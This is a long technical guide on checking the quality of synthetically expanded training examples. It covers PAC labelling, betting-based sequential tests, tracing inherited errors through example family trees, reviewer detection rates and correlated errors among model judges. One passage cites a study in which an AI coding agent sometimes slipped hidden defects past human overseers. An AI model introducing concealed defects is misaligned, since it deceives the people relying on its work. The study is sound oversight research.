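PAC labelling limits errors as a share of the whole batch, including the examples that people have corrected. The method proposed in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead limits them as a share of the labels accepted without review. If reviewers correct 300 of 900 examples and 36 of the other 600 are wrong, the error share is 4% by the first measure and 6% by the second.

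In one method, people first check a random calibration sample. For each unread example, a script then calculates what proportion of the wrong examples in the sample had lower uncertainty. A small proportion is evidence that the unread example is correct, because few known errors had uncertainty that low. The script accepts as many of the most certain examples as it can while keeping the estimated error rate among them within the target.

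A team short of human checks can delete the examples that the script leaves out without reviewing them and continue with the accepted ones, whereas PAC labelling requires people to read everything above the threshold. But the deleted examples will mostly be the difficult ones, so the next round will contain fewer cases like them.

The guarantee is also weaker for a single round, because it limits the error rate only on average over many repetitions. In one test on multiple-choice questions with a target of 10%, 46% of runs with 100 calibration examples exceeded the target, and in a tenth of runs the error rate was above 13.9%. With 1,000 calibration examples, about half of runs still exceeded the target, but usually by little. A team that cannot risk a bad round would need to set the target well below the error rate it can tolerate.

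Low error rates make calibration harder, because the method learns only from wrong examples. Huang and colleagues found that results varied widely with ten wrong examples in the calibration sample and much less with 50. At an error rate of 5%, finding 50 takes about 1,000 checks. The method suits a large batch from an unreliable model better than round 2 of the running example.

Poor scores again reduce the number of correct labels accepted more than they raise the error rate. In a test on images with a target error rate of 5%, the method accepted 64% of the correct labels with one score and only 12% with another, and the error rate was close to 5% in both cases. The average error rate can also meet the target while the rate for one topic exceeds it. This happened in a test on three academic subjects until the researchers applied the method to each subject separately.

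### Renewing the guarantee each round

To cover the whole loop, the team applies PAC labelling to each round with a failure probability of δ/T, which is 1% for δ = 5% and T = 5 rounds. As in the earlier audits, reviewers must check against intent.

The guarantee applies only to the list of examples the script sampled from, so a threshold from round 2 does not guarantee anything about round 3. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, show how quickly a calibrated threshold can go out of date. They divided a microscope slide of pancreas tissue, with more than 100,000 cells, into 206 regions. As a model worked through the regions, the mix of cell types and the model's scores for each type changed, sometimes abruptly.

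They have an expert check a random 10% of every batch. If too many of the checked cells fall outside the model's list of plausible types, the method lengthens the lists for later batches and accepts fewer labels automatically. Up to 70% of cells bypassed expert review, and the cumulative error stayed below the 10% target. But the proof covers only the long-run average error. In a five-round loop, a single bad round could seed thousands of examples before the average recovered. A bad batch of cells does less damage because later cells aren't generated from earlier ones.

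The team must also finish generating, filtering and scoring a round before it draws the sample. It can use the verdicts to improve the judge for the next round, but if it reranks the current round with the improved judge, it needs a fresh sample to set the threshold.

All these guarantees assume the reviewers' verdicts are correct. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adapts PAC labelling to an imperfect labeller as part of a method for estimating the chance of failures that testing has not yet revealed. The adapted version must reserve part of the tolerance and part of the failure probability for the labeller's mistakes. In one comparison, it needed an average of 3,297 true labels, versus 3,045 when every label was a true one.

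### Looking again after more checks

If reviewers find one error in 92 checks, the team may want to continue to 130 checks, where the table allows one error, and then to 165 and 198 if necessary. Each plan alone accepts a round with a 5% error rate at most 1% of the time. But a team that can stop at any of the four points accepts such a round 2.3% of the time, because it has four chances to accept the round by luck.

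If the team knows in advance when it will look at the results, it can divide the failure probability among the looks. With four looks, each allotted 0.25%, the first requires 120 clean checks instead of 92. If the team wants to look after every check, it can use a test based on betting.

The test starts with one unit of imaginary wealth. A script multiplies the wealth by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.042) after each correct example and by 0.01/0.05 (0.2) after each wrong one. Each factor is the probability of that verdict in a round that is 1% wrong, divided by its probability in a round that is 5% wrong. At an error share of 5%, the average factor is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average, and at higher error shares it shrinks on average. If the error share is 5% or more, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1 in 100. *From Approachability Residuals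 to Anytime-Valid Evidence* (2026) proves the general rule that stopping when wealth reaches 1/α keeps the chance of a false result at or below α, however often anyone checks the wealth.

The team accepts the round when the wealth reaches 100:

| Errors found | Checks in a plan with a fixed sample size | Checks in the betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 112 |
| 1 | 130 | 152 |
| 2 | 165 | 192 |
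| 3 | 198 | 232 |

Because the betting test can stop at any time, it needs about 20 to 35 more checks than the fixed plan in each row. But a team using a fixed plan must commit to one row, while the betting test can use all of them. If 1% of the round is wrong and the team gives up after 232 checks, the betting test accepts the round about 83% of the time and takes 167 checks on average. The fixed plan with c = 3 accepts it 86% of the time but always takes 198 checks. These figures assume the checks are independent, which is nearly true if the round is much larger than the sample.

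The best bets depend on how many checks remain. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that a bettor with a deadline needs to consider only the current wealth and the current step. When the test chooses between two specific error rates by a fixed deadline, the best strategy has the structure of a classical fixed-sample-size test. A team with exactly 198 checks for a round therefore has little reason to prefer the betting test, unless it hopes to save some checks for later.

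Older sequential tests also stop early when a batch is clearly bad. Klie and colleagues simulated one on two datasets with known errors, using a plan designed to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. For news sentences with 6.4% errors, the test needed 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a single fixed sample. For film reviews with 2.0% errors, midway between the two limits, it needed 462 even with a cap on checks, compared with 682 for a fixed sample. With looser limits and no cap, it needed about twice as many checks on the film reviews as a fixed sample.

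*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines betting with the thresholds of PAC labelling. Its system answers confident queries with a fast model, except for a random share that it sends to a slow model as an audit. The slow model also handles all the other queries. A script tracks a separate wealth for each possible threshold and uses the highest threshold for which that wealth and the wealth of every lower threshold have reached 1/δ. In one test with a tolerance of 8%, the slow model handled only 19% of queries. The method measures errors against the slow model's answers, which may be wrong. In an expansion loop, human reviewers would replace the slow model, and the threshold could rise during a round as evidence accumulated.

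### When a round fails

A failed test shows only that the evidence was too weak to accept the round. One error in 92 checks fails the strictest plan but could still come from a round with an error share of 1%, while a dozen errors leave little doubt that the round is bad. The remedy depends on how many errors reviewers found and whether those errors have something in common.

If a round fails its test, the team can **check more examples**. If it has been using a betting test, it can continue that test. Otherwise, it can correct the riskiest examples and test again with a new sample, because the old sample describes the round before the corrections. The new test needs its own share of the failure probability. Checking more works for a round that narrowly failed, but a bad round soon requires too many reviews. In round 4 of the mixed plan, 12.4% of the 8,100 examples are wrong before checking.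 Even if the team knew the error rates of the three strata exactly and started with the worst, it would have to review about 1,840 examples to bring that share down to 5%.

**Discarding a stratum** takes no reviewer time. In the same round, discarding the hard stratum, which has a 55% error rate, lowers the error rate among the remaining examples to 7.7%. To reach 4%, the team would also have to discard the middle stratum, leaving 4,860 examples. Raising the fan-out from three to five would restore round 5 to its planned 24,300, but each missed error would have five children instead of three. The set would also lose its examples of conflicting rules, which may be what a model most needs to learn from. As a compromise, the team could keep these examples out of the prompts until someone has time to correct them. If the team chooses what to discard after seeing the sample, it should test the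 remaining examples with a new sample.

The team can **return to the last accepted round**, delete the failed one and generate another from the same parents. This makes sense when the errors occur in every stratum, which suggests a problem with the generator. Klie and colleagues list analysing difficult cases, revising the guidelines and retraining annotators among the remedies for a poor batch of human labels, and the generator's guidance can be revised in the same way. Without such a change, the new round will probably be as bad as the old one. Repeating the attempt until a round passes is also dangerous, because if each bad round has a 1% chance of passing, there is an 18% chance that at least one in twenty will pass. The team should therefore count every attempt as a round when it divides δ.

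Another option is to generate more children from accepted parents instead of adding further rounds. The front-loaded plan produces 900 verified examples in round 2. If the model wrote 39 children from each, the set would reach the same 36,300 examples with about 1,755 errors (4.8%) instead of 4,391 (12.1%). This assumes the fresh error rate stays at 5%, which is doubtful when the model writes 39 variations on one example. The duplicate filter would also probably reject many of those variations.

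When the fresh error rate is at or above the tolerance, a round cannot reliably pass without corrections, even if every parent is correct. Once the team has too few checks left to make those corrections, it should stop expanding or make the next round smaller. After PAC labelling in round 2, 530 checks remained, which was not enough for a round 3 of 2,700 examples. With one child per parent instead of three, round 3 would have 900 examples and need about 490 checks.

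## Tracing a discovered error to its ancestors and descendants

When reviewers find a wrong example, it may have copied its mistake from a parent that is still in the pool, and its own children may have copied the mistake in turn. Correcting only that example is quickest, but it leaves any related errors in place. If the team knows where each example came from, a few more checks can uncover dozens of other errors.

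### What to record for each example

A script should write these records while it generates the examples, because they are hard to reconstruct later. For each example, it should keep:

- a permanent identifier and the round number
- the identifiers of all the examples in the prompt
- the version of the prompt and of any guidance
- the exact version and settings of the model
- the scores from filters and automatic judges
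- every human verdict and edit, and whether the reviewer checked against intent or against the parent

The model version matters because a small change to a prompt or a silent model update can change the output, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes. If errors begin with a new version, the team should suspect every example that version generated, regardless of its parents. Rejected examples are worth keeping too. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a tool for generating training data, says that seed identifiers, validation scores and dropped examples are often as useful during development as the final data. If a filter rejected two siblings of a wrong example for the same mistake, their parent probably caused the mistake.

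*CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that keeps much of this history automatically. Each step adds an entry to the example's record with the step's name and version, the time, a code that identifies the settings, and notes such as the model's name. The library never changes an existing entry, and it saves rejected examples with the reason for rejection. The standard record has no field for parent examples, so a team using the library for expansion would have to store the parents' identifiers in the general metadata field.

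In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) show how much harder the task is without such records. They used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular training datasets and trace each one's sources, producing a family tree of 430 datasets. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Its developers had not included the test directly, but the problems came from two source datasets that had included it. The method can't recover a source that a dataset's creators did not report, but unlike a search for similar text, it can link a child dataset to its parent even when the two share no wording.

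### One family tree

Suppose the hearing example, which wrongly omits ethics, went undetected in round 1, and its child about the spirits importer repeated the mistake in round 2. After round 5, a reviewer reads a round 3 example in which a brewer asks what doctors say about drinking in pregnancy and gets advice on pricing.

The reviewer first checks the brewer example's ancestors against intent and finds that the importer example and the hearing example are both wrong. The hearing example's parent is a verified seed, so the hearing example is the earliest wrong ancestor. Finding it took two further checks. A script then follows the links forward and *quarantines* the hearing example's 120 descendants, keeping them out of prompts and the finished set without deleting them.

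The table compares this with simpler responses, assuming nobody has corrected anything else in the family. The figures for h = 0.5 are averages for a family in which the hearing, importer and brewer examples are all wrong.

| Response | Further checks | Examples corrected or quarantined | Wrong ones among them if h = 1 | If h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the brewer example only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
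| Also quarantine its descendants | 0 | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| Correct the brewer, importer and hearing examples | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quarantine the hearing example and all its descendants | 2 | 121 | 121 | 25 |

Most errors don't begin in round 1, so most families are smaller. In the running example with h = 1 and no earlier checks, a wrong example drawn at random from round 5 belongs to a family of about 39 wrong examples on average, though some families have only one member.

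Reviewers should check every ancestor instead of stopping at the first correct one. The hearing example's child, about a delivery schedule, has a correct response, but the reason attached to it may still be "leave ethics out", which can lead to errors in its own children. In a five-round loop, no example has more than four generated ancestors, so checking all of them takes 20 minutes at most.

The parent of the earliest wrong example may also have caused the error, even if the parent is correct. If the seed's other children also leave ethics out, the seed's reason is ambiguous and all 363 of its descendants are suspect. To narrow down the cause, the team can regenerate the hearing example from the same seed with different settings. CuratorKIT does something similar when an answer is not supported by its source text. It retries up to five times with lower randomness, a stricter prompt or a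 rewritten question, and classifies the fault by which attempt succeeds.

A quarantine based on parent links can miss copies that entered the pool by another route. Li, Shang and colleagues found that 46% of one instruction collection was redundant, because it included the Self-Instruct data from more than one source. The script should therefore also search the rest of the pool for examples that closely resemble the wrong ones.

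### Rechecking or regenerating the family

Reading the other 118 examples in the hearing example's family would take almost ten hours. Reviewers can shorten this by starting from the hearing example and reading only the children of examples they have found wrong. With h = 0.5, this takes about 33 more checks and brings the known errors to about 20 of the 25. The other 101 examples can then return to the pool with about six errors among them, close to the fresh error rate. With h = 1, every child is wrong and this method saves no checks, so reviewers should instead sample each branch and regenerate the rest.

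If the team regenerates the descendants by expanding the corrected hearing example over the same four rounds, about 20 of the 120 new ones will be wrong when h = 1. If the model instead writes all 120 directly from verified examples, only about six will be wrong. Using many different verified examples as parents reduces the risk of near-duplicates.

### The cumulative knowledge process

Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022), in *Is This Correct?*, studied what happens when people trace errors backwards but nobody clears the whole family. Their examples are scientific papers that rely on earlier papers, and software that relies on existing libraries. In their model, the *cumulative knowledge process*, a body of knowledge grows by one item at a time:

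1. The new item builds on one existing item. Items with more children are more likely to be chosen, with a probability proportional to one plus the number of children. Items already marked false can't be chosen and don't count as children.
2. With probability ε, the new item contains an error of its own.
3. With probability p, someone checks the new item and follows its line of ancestors back d links (the paper calls this depth k).
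4. If the check reaches an item with an error of its own, or one already marked false, every item on the path from there to the new item is marked false.

Everything that builds on a wrong item is also wrong, so h = 1. But an item that follows correctly from a wrong parent looks sound until a check reaches the source of the error. Each step of a check therefore compares an item with its parent, and a check of depth 5 examines six items. Other descendants of the same error stay in the pool, and their number keeps growing.

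To study a single error, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues start with one wrong item and let the tree grow without new errors. Either checks eventually mark every item false and growth stops, or the family has some chance of surviving for ever. The current version of the paper proves the following:

| Chance of a check (p) | Depth (d) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6/7 | 5 or more | The error is certain to be eliminated |
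| At most 1/4 | Any depth above 1, even unlimited | The error can survive for ever |
| Anything below 1 | 2 | The error can survive for ever |
| Between 1/4 and 6/7 | 3 or more | Open |

The paper also leaves open whether depths of 3 or 4 can ever be enough.

Even unlimited depth fails when checks are rare, because each check clears only one line of descent. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove this by tracking a sum, the number of pieces into which checks have broken the wrong tree plus the number of childless items in those pieces. More than half of new items attach to an item that already has children. Without a check, each of these raises the sum by one, while a check lowers it by at most two. On average, the sum rises by more than 1/2 − 2p per new item, so it keeps growing if p is 1/4 or less.

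A depth of 2 fails for a different reason. Once a check has marked the original error false, the top item of a remaining piece looks sound, and only its parent's label reveals the problem. A check two links deep reaches that parent only if the new item attaches directly to the top item, which becomes less likely as the piece grows. By the time this happens, the piece may contain many branches that can continue in the same way.

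### Why frequent, deep checks eliminate the error

The elimination proof gives each item in the wrong tree a weight of

**(1 + number of children) × 2^(links from the top of its piece)**

and shows that the total weight shrinks on average. Items far from the top weigh more because checks have more difficulty reaching the top from there.

For example, suppose a wrong item has three children, which have no children of their own. The wrong item has a weight of 4 and each child has a weight of 2, for a total of 10. A new item then attaches to one of the children. Without a check, the new item adds 4 and its parent's weight rises by 2, so the total becomes 16. A check marks the new item, its parent and the top item false. The two remaining children then become the tops of their own pieces, with a weight of 1 each, and the total falls to 2.

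In general, let Φ be the weight of the piece that receives the new item, and let D be the sum of (1 + number of children) over its items. A new item attached j links below the top adds at most 3 × 2^j to the weight, which averages 3Φ/D over all possible parents. A check that reaches beyond the top removes the top item and moves everything else at least one link closer to the top of a piece, so the weight at least halves. In a piece with at least d items, the chance of such a check is at least p(2d − 3)/D. The average change in weight is therefore at most

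**(Φ/D) × (3 − p(2d − 3)/2)**

This is zero or less when p(2d − 3) is at least 6, which for d = 5 means p ≥ 6/7. In a piece with fewer than d items, every check reaches beyond the top, and a similar calculation again gives p ≥ 6/7. Greater depth therefore does not lower the checking rate this proof requires. Because the weight is never negative and shrinks on average, it must eventually settle at some value. Each new item changes the weight by at least 1, so it can settle only at zero.

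The result extends to a process in which new errors keep appearing. With ε = 5%, the proof's condition holds for p = 87% and d = 5. The process then leaves, on average, fewer than 0.7 undetected wrong items for every 100 correct ones.

When checks are less frequent, depth can still limit the size of each surviving family. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues state that if p ≥ 12/(2d − 3), the largest connected piece of the wrong tree grows no faster than about t^0.55 after t items, so it becomes a vanishing fraction of all items. For p = 1/4, this requires a depth of 26. However, the detailed proof covers only values of p up to 1/6, which require a depth of at least 38. At that depth, the bound is about 65 million times t^0.55, which is smaller than t only when t exceeds about 10^17. The bound is therefore uninformative for a set of 36,300 examples. It also applies to each piece separately, so many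 small pieces could together contain a large number of errors.

### Several parents and other growth rules

*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) proves that sufficiently frequent and deep checks also eliminate errors under much more general conditions. New items may have several parents, chosen either evenly or with a preference for those with many children. An adversary may add a small share of the items and choose their parents. The result also holds when checks miss some errors at random, if the checks are frequent enough to compensate.

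A wrong ancestor is easier to reach when items have several parents, because there are more paths to it and the shortest is often short. Suppose new items favour parents with many children, and a separate check runs through each parent with probability p. If every item has two parents, the proof for a single error then requires a depth of 3 and p of at least 79%. With eight parents, as in a Self-Instruct prompt, a depth of 2 and p of about 69% are enough. These depths are not directly comparable with those in the earlier paper, because a check here can stop at an item whose parent is already marked false.

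The number of items to read grows quickly, however. If each item has eight parents, checking a new item and all its ancestors to a depth of 2 can mean reading 73 items: the new item, its 8 parents and 64 grandparents. At five minutes each, this would take about six hours. The model also treats an item as wrong if any of its parents is wrong, but a generator given one faulty example and seven good ones may still write a correct item.

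Brandenberger and colleagues also prove that if each new item triggers at most one check and p is less than ε, an error can survive forever under any growth rule and at any depth. New errors then appear faster than checks can remove their sources. In the running example, spreading 1,200 checks evenly covers 3.3% of the examples, which is below the fresh error rate of 5%.

For trees in which every item has one parent, later work shows that if a single error is certain to be eliminated, checking more often or more deeply never allows it to survive. This answers a question the first paper left open, but the exact threshold, which lies between 1/4 and 6/7, remains unknown.

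### How well the process fits example expansion

Most teams cannot check at the rate in the elimination theorem. In the running example, a team using p = 6/7 would have to start about 31,100 checks, and each could cover five generated examples. Even the simpler branching condition, with its two-thirds threshold, required too many checks. The theorem also concerns a process that never ends, while a team can stop after five rounds.

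Inherited errors are harder to detect in this process than in expansion, because its checks start only from new items and compare each item with its parent. These checks must trace back through an item's ancestors to detect an inherited error. Checks against intent need to trace back only to find the source, which is at most four generated ancestors away in a five-round loop. In another respect, the process makes errors easier to catch, because a check that reaches the source always recognises it, while real reviewers sometimes miss errors.

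Brandenberger and colleagues assume that a check does not expose the other descendants of a wrong item. They point out that when someone finds an error in a scientific paper, no central agency contacts everyone whose work relies on it. The most important difference is that a team with complete records can find those descendants with a script, so finding any one member of a family is enough to quarantine all of it.

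Suppose that h = 1, reviewers miss nothing, and the team checks random examples from the finished set. It traces every error it finds to its source, skips examples already in quarantine, and replaces each wrong family with children of verified examples. The 1,200 checks would cover about 840 random examples and 360 ancestors. They would uncover about 14 of the 15 families that began in round 1, but only about 24 of the 990 errors that began in round 5. About 11.7% of the set would still be wrong, compared with 18.8% if the team spread its checks evenly without tracing, and 12.1% under the front-loaded plan. Tracing can therefore make up for starting late when errors are strongly inherited, and it also lets the team see examples from every round. With a lower h, families contain fewer wrong examples, so tracing removes fewer errors.

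Quarantining a family does not undo its effect on a generator that has already trained on it. The records should therefore list which examples each version of the generator and the judge trained on, and which ones appeared in their instructions. After finding a serious error, the team can retrain from a version that predates the error and audit everything the affected version generated.

*DebugLM* (2026) describes a possible alternative to retraining. The method trains a model to identify, in a debug mode, the training datasets a response draws on. Developers can then target a particular dataset's influence. Because the method identifies whole datasets instead of single examples, a team would have to label each round or family as a separate dataset before training. Even then, the method could not single out the hearing example within its family.

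## Allowing for mistakes by reviewers and automatic checkers

Many of the calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every wrong example they read, but real reviewers miss some. More checks can make up for random misses. For example, a detection rate of s = 0.8 raised the required verification rate from 49% to 61%. More checks do not help when reviewers all make the same mistake, such as the misreading that leads every reviewer to pass the hearing example.

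Systematic misses also build up over the rounds. Suppose 1% of the children of correct parents contain a mistake that no reviewer recognises, and all their descendants copy it. After t rounds, the share of examples with this mistake is 1 − 0.99^t, which is 4.9% after five rounds and 39.5% after fifty, even if reviewers check every example. In the running example, about 1,190 examples in round 5 would be wrong, which nearly uses up a tolerance of 5%.

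### Measuring the detection rate

The most direct way to measure s is to plant errors. Someone outside the review writes wrong examples, and a script mixes them into the queue and removes them after the review. If reviewers reject 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of s is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. Given that interval, the team would have to check between 55% and 73% of the round to catch 49% of all wrong examples.

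Planted errors have to be wrong and still look natural. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made clinical notes with one known error each in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by a panel of models. In most of the failures, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A second person should therefore confirm each planted error before the review starts.

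The test also needs correct examples. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, uses some drafts with no defect and others with one wrong figure, such as transposed digits or a number from the wrong period. The correct drafts reveal the false alarm rate f, the chance that a reviewer rejects a correct example. If reviewers reject a share q of a random sample, the estimated error share is

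**(q − f)/(s − f)**

With s = 0.8 and f = 2%, a rejection rate of 6% implies an error share of 5.1%, and about a third of the rejected examples would be correct. Missed errors also make a clean audit weaker evidence, so each round needs 92/0.8 = 115 clean checks instead of 92.

Second reviews measure s using naturally occurring errors. Suppose two people read all of round 1 separately. The first finds 12 wrong examples and the second finds 10, with 8 in common. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 10, so the first reviewer's estimated detection rate is 80%. The estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15 wrong examples, one more than the 14 they found between them. Before using these figures, the team has to settle the six examples the reviewers disagree on, because some may be false alarms.

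This method overestimates s when both reviewers miss the same errors. If five more examples wrongly leave ethics out and both reviewers pass them, the estimate stays at 80%, although the first reviewer found only 12 of the 20 errors, or 60%. Planted errors can reveal this blind spot, but only if someone thinks to include that kind of mistake. The person who wrote the principles is a good choice to write the planted errors.

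### When a second review is worth more than a new example

If reviewers miss errors at random and the examples in a round are equally risky and influential, it is always better to check a new example than to recheck one that has passed. When a share p of the round is wrong and a review catches an error with probability s, a first review of an example finds an error with probability ps. A second review of an example that has passed finds one with probability ps(1 − s)/(1 − ps). For p = 5% and s = 0.8, these probabilities are 4% and 0.8%.

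Between rounds, the order can change because an early error has more descendants. The table applies the earlier calculation of net value to the mixed plan, which checks all of round 1 and 225 examples in each later round, with h = 1 and s = 0.8:

| Next check | Chance that the example is wrong | Net value, in wrong examples |
|---|---|---|
| Second review in round 1 | 1.0% | 0.62 |
| First review in round 2 | 6.0% | 1.52 |
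| First review in round 3 | 9.5% | 0.89 |
| First review in round 4 | 13.4% | 0.41 |
| First review in round 5 | 17.5% | 0.14 |

The team would therefore do better to move some checks from rounds 4 and 5 to a second review of round 1, as long as it leaves enough late checks to detect new kinds of mistake. But if h = 0.5, a second review in round 1 is worth only 0.06, slightly less than a first review in round 5.

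A second review is also worthwhile for topics where a mistake could do serious harm, and for the seeds, because each has 363 descendants. Two independent readings reduce the misses from 20% to 4%. The second reader should always be someone likely to interpret the principles independently, since a colleague with the same misunderstanding would miss the same mistakes.

### Misses when errors are rare

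Reviewers' detection rate can fall as the examples improve and errors become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known image-search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers' detection rate fell similarly, from 93% to 70%, the verification rate needed to catch 49% of errors would rise from 52% to 70%.

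Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people want more evidence before reporting a target, but it did not reliably change their ability to tell targets from other objects. The shift in how much evidence they wanted was large, and professionals such as radiologists showed no significant advantage over novices. The shift was larger when people received feedback after every image, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average.

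Judging an example of behaviour is more like sorting cases into categories than searching an image. Caruso and colleagues point out that when people sort without feedback, they may instead broaden a category as its members become rare. A reviewer who sees few clear errors might therefore start to reject borderline examples. Including planted errors and known correct examples in each round would show whether reviewers were becoming stricter or more lenient.

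Planting errors can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for two rare letters. Adding trials with known targets raised the share they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. But in a related experiment that planted only one of the letters, people became no better at finding the other. So if every planted error is a response that moralizes too much, reviewers may not get better at noticing responses that wrongly leave ethics out.

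Evidence on the alternatives is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one research team tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, though they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the problem and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

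Reviewers' confidence is no substitute for measuring s. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants who missed defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not reveal the fault, and others misread evidence of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

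### Disagreement about the desired behaviour

Two reviewers can disagree even when neither has overlooked anything. Suppose the owner of a betting shop asks for an advertising slogan, and the response provides one along with the number of a gambling helpline. One reviewer calls the helpline number moralizing, while the other considers it normal practice in the trade, like the seed's remark that the tobacco industry is heavily regulated.

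A majority vote would label this example without settling the rule. If 60% of reviewers favour one rule and 40% the other, a random panel of three will follow the more popular rule in only 65% of such cases, so the accepted examples would teach both.

When two reviewers disagree, they should first exchange reasons. If one withdraws their verdict after seeing what the other noticed, the disagreement came from an ordinary miss and counts towards the estimate of s. If both stand by their verdicts, the specification is probably unclear. The person responsible for the principles should then make a ruling and add it to the specification, with the reason and an example on each side of the line. The team should keep disputed examples out of the prompts until they have the ruling. A script can find earlier examples that the ruling may affect.

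Human raters often disagree with one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared individual human raters' scores with the rounded average of the other raters' scores on six collections of essays, dialogues and answers. The two matched exactly in 51% to 73% of cases, depending on the collection.

Written criteria can make grading more consistent. Fox and colleagues had two models grade how serious it would be to omit particular clinical details. Without a written rubric, the models' agreement had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric, kappa rose to 0.66, although the second comparison used a different pair of models and more items. Two clinicians later used the rubric to grade separate sets of findings. Their grades matched the existing ones exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were one grade away in the rest.

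A reviewer's ruling may not be final. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's criteria for correctness are subjective and change. The team should number the versions of its specification and record which version each reviewer used. Otherwise, a change in the rules could be mistaken for a change in the error share.

### A model that checks everything

A language model can read all 36,300 examples, so a team can have it accept or reject every example before people see any. People then audit both groups. Suppose 45 of the 900 examples in round 2 are wrong. A model judge rejects 30 of them, along with 90 correct examples, and the team has 225 checks:

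| Judge's verdict | Examples | Wrong | Human checks | Wrong examples people find if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 120 | 30 | 120 | 30 |
| Accepted | 780 | 15 | 105, chosen at random | 2 |

This leaves about 13 wrong examples, compared with 34 after 225 random checks. If people audited only the rejections, they would have no evidence of the 15 errors that the judge accepted. If they audited only the acceptances and a script deleted the rejections, the set would lose 90 correct examples to remove 30 wrong ones. In later rounds, the judge will reject more examples than people can read, so reviewers should sample both groups and weight the results as in the stratified spot-check.

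In a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments, adding ordinary review, which can catch errors a model has not flagged, helped more jurisdictions reach their target than perfecting the model did. The simulation, in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), assumes that people correct most of the real errors they review. When the model flagged 60% of the errors it could potentially detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did so when they combined this with ordinary review. With perfect detection, 21 reached it by reviewing flagged cases alone.

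Omissions can be especially difficult for model judges to detect. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with a single flaw. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered information, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions, voting and automatic prompt optimisation did not raise detection to a usable level.

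The judge detected omissions better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the better of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6%. The response in the hearing example similarly omits the objections the founder asked for. A judge should therefore list everything a request asks for and look for each item in the response. People who audit the accepted examples can use the same list.

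### Different models, the same mistakes

Adding a second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the round 2 example, one judge misses 15 of the 45 wrong examples. If a second judge also misses a third of the 45, both judges miss 5 of the same examples when their misses are independent, and about 11 when the correlation between their misses is 0.56.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correction used for siblings in the pilot also applies to judges. Dividing their number n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between their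 errors, gives an effective number of 1.4 for these three. Ten judges, built from five smaller open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5.

A higher effective number does not always mean more accurate verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different developers.

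Choosing judges from different developers may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different developers (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

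Models are particularly likely to share an error when one of them is confident. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters, but a team whose specification leaves rules unstated would have the same problem.

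Unanimous approval by several model judges is therefore a poor reason to skip the random human checks. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. The verified examples from round 1 can serve as this set if the team records the original errors and leaves some examples out of the judges' instructions.

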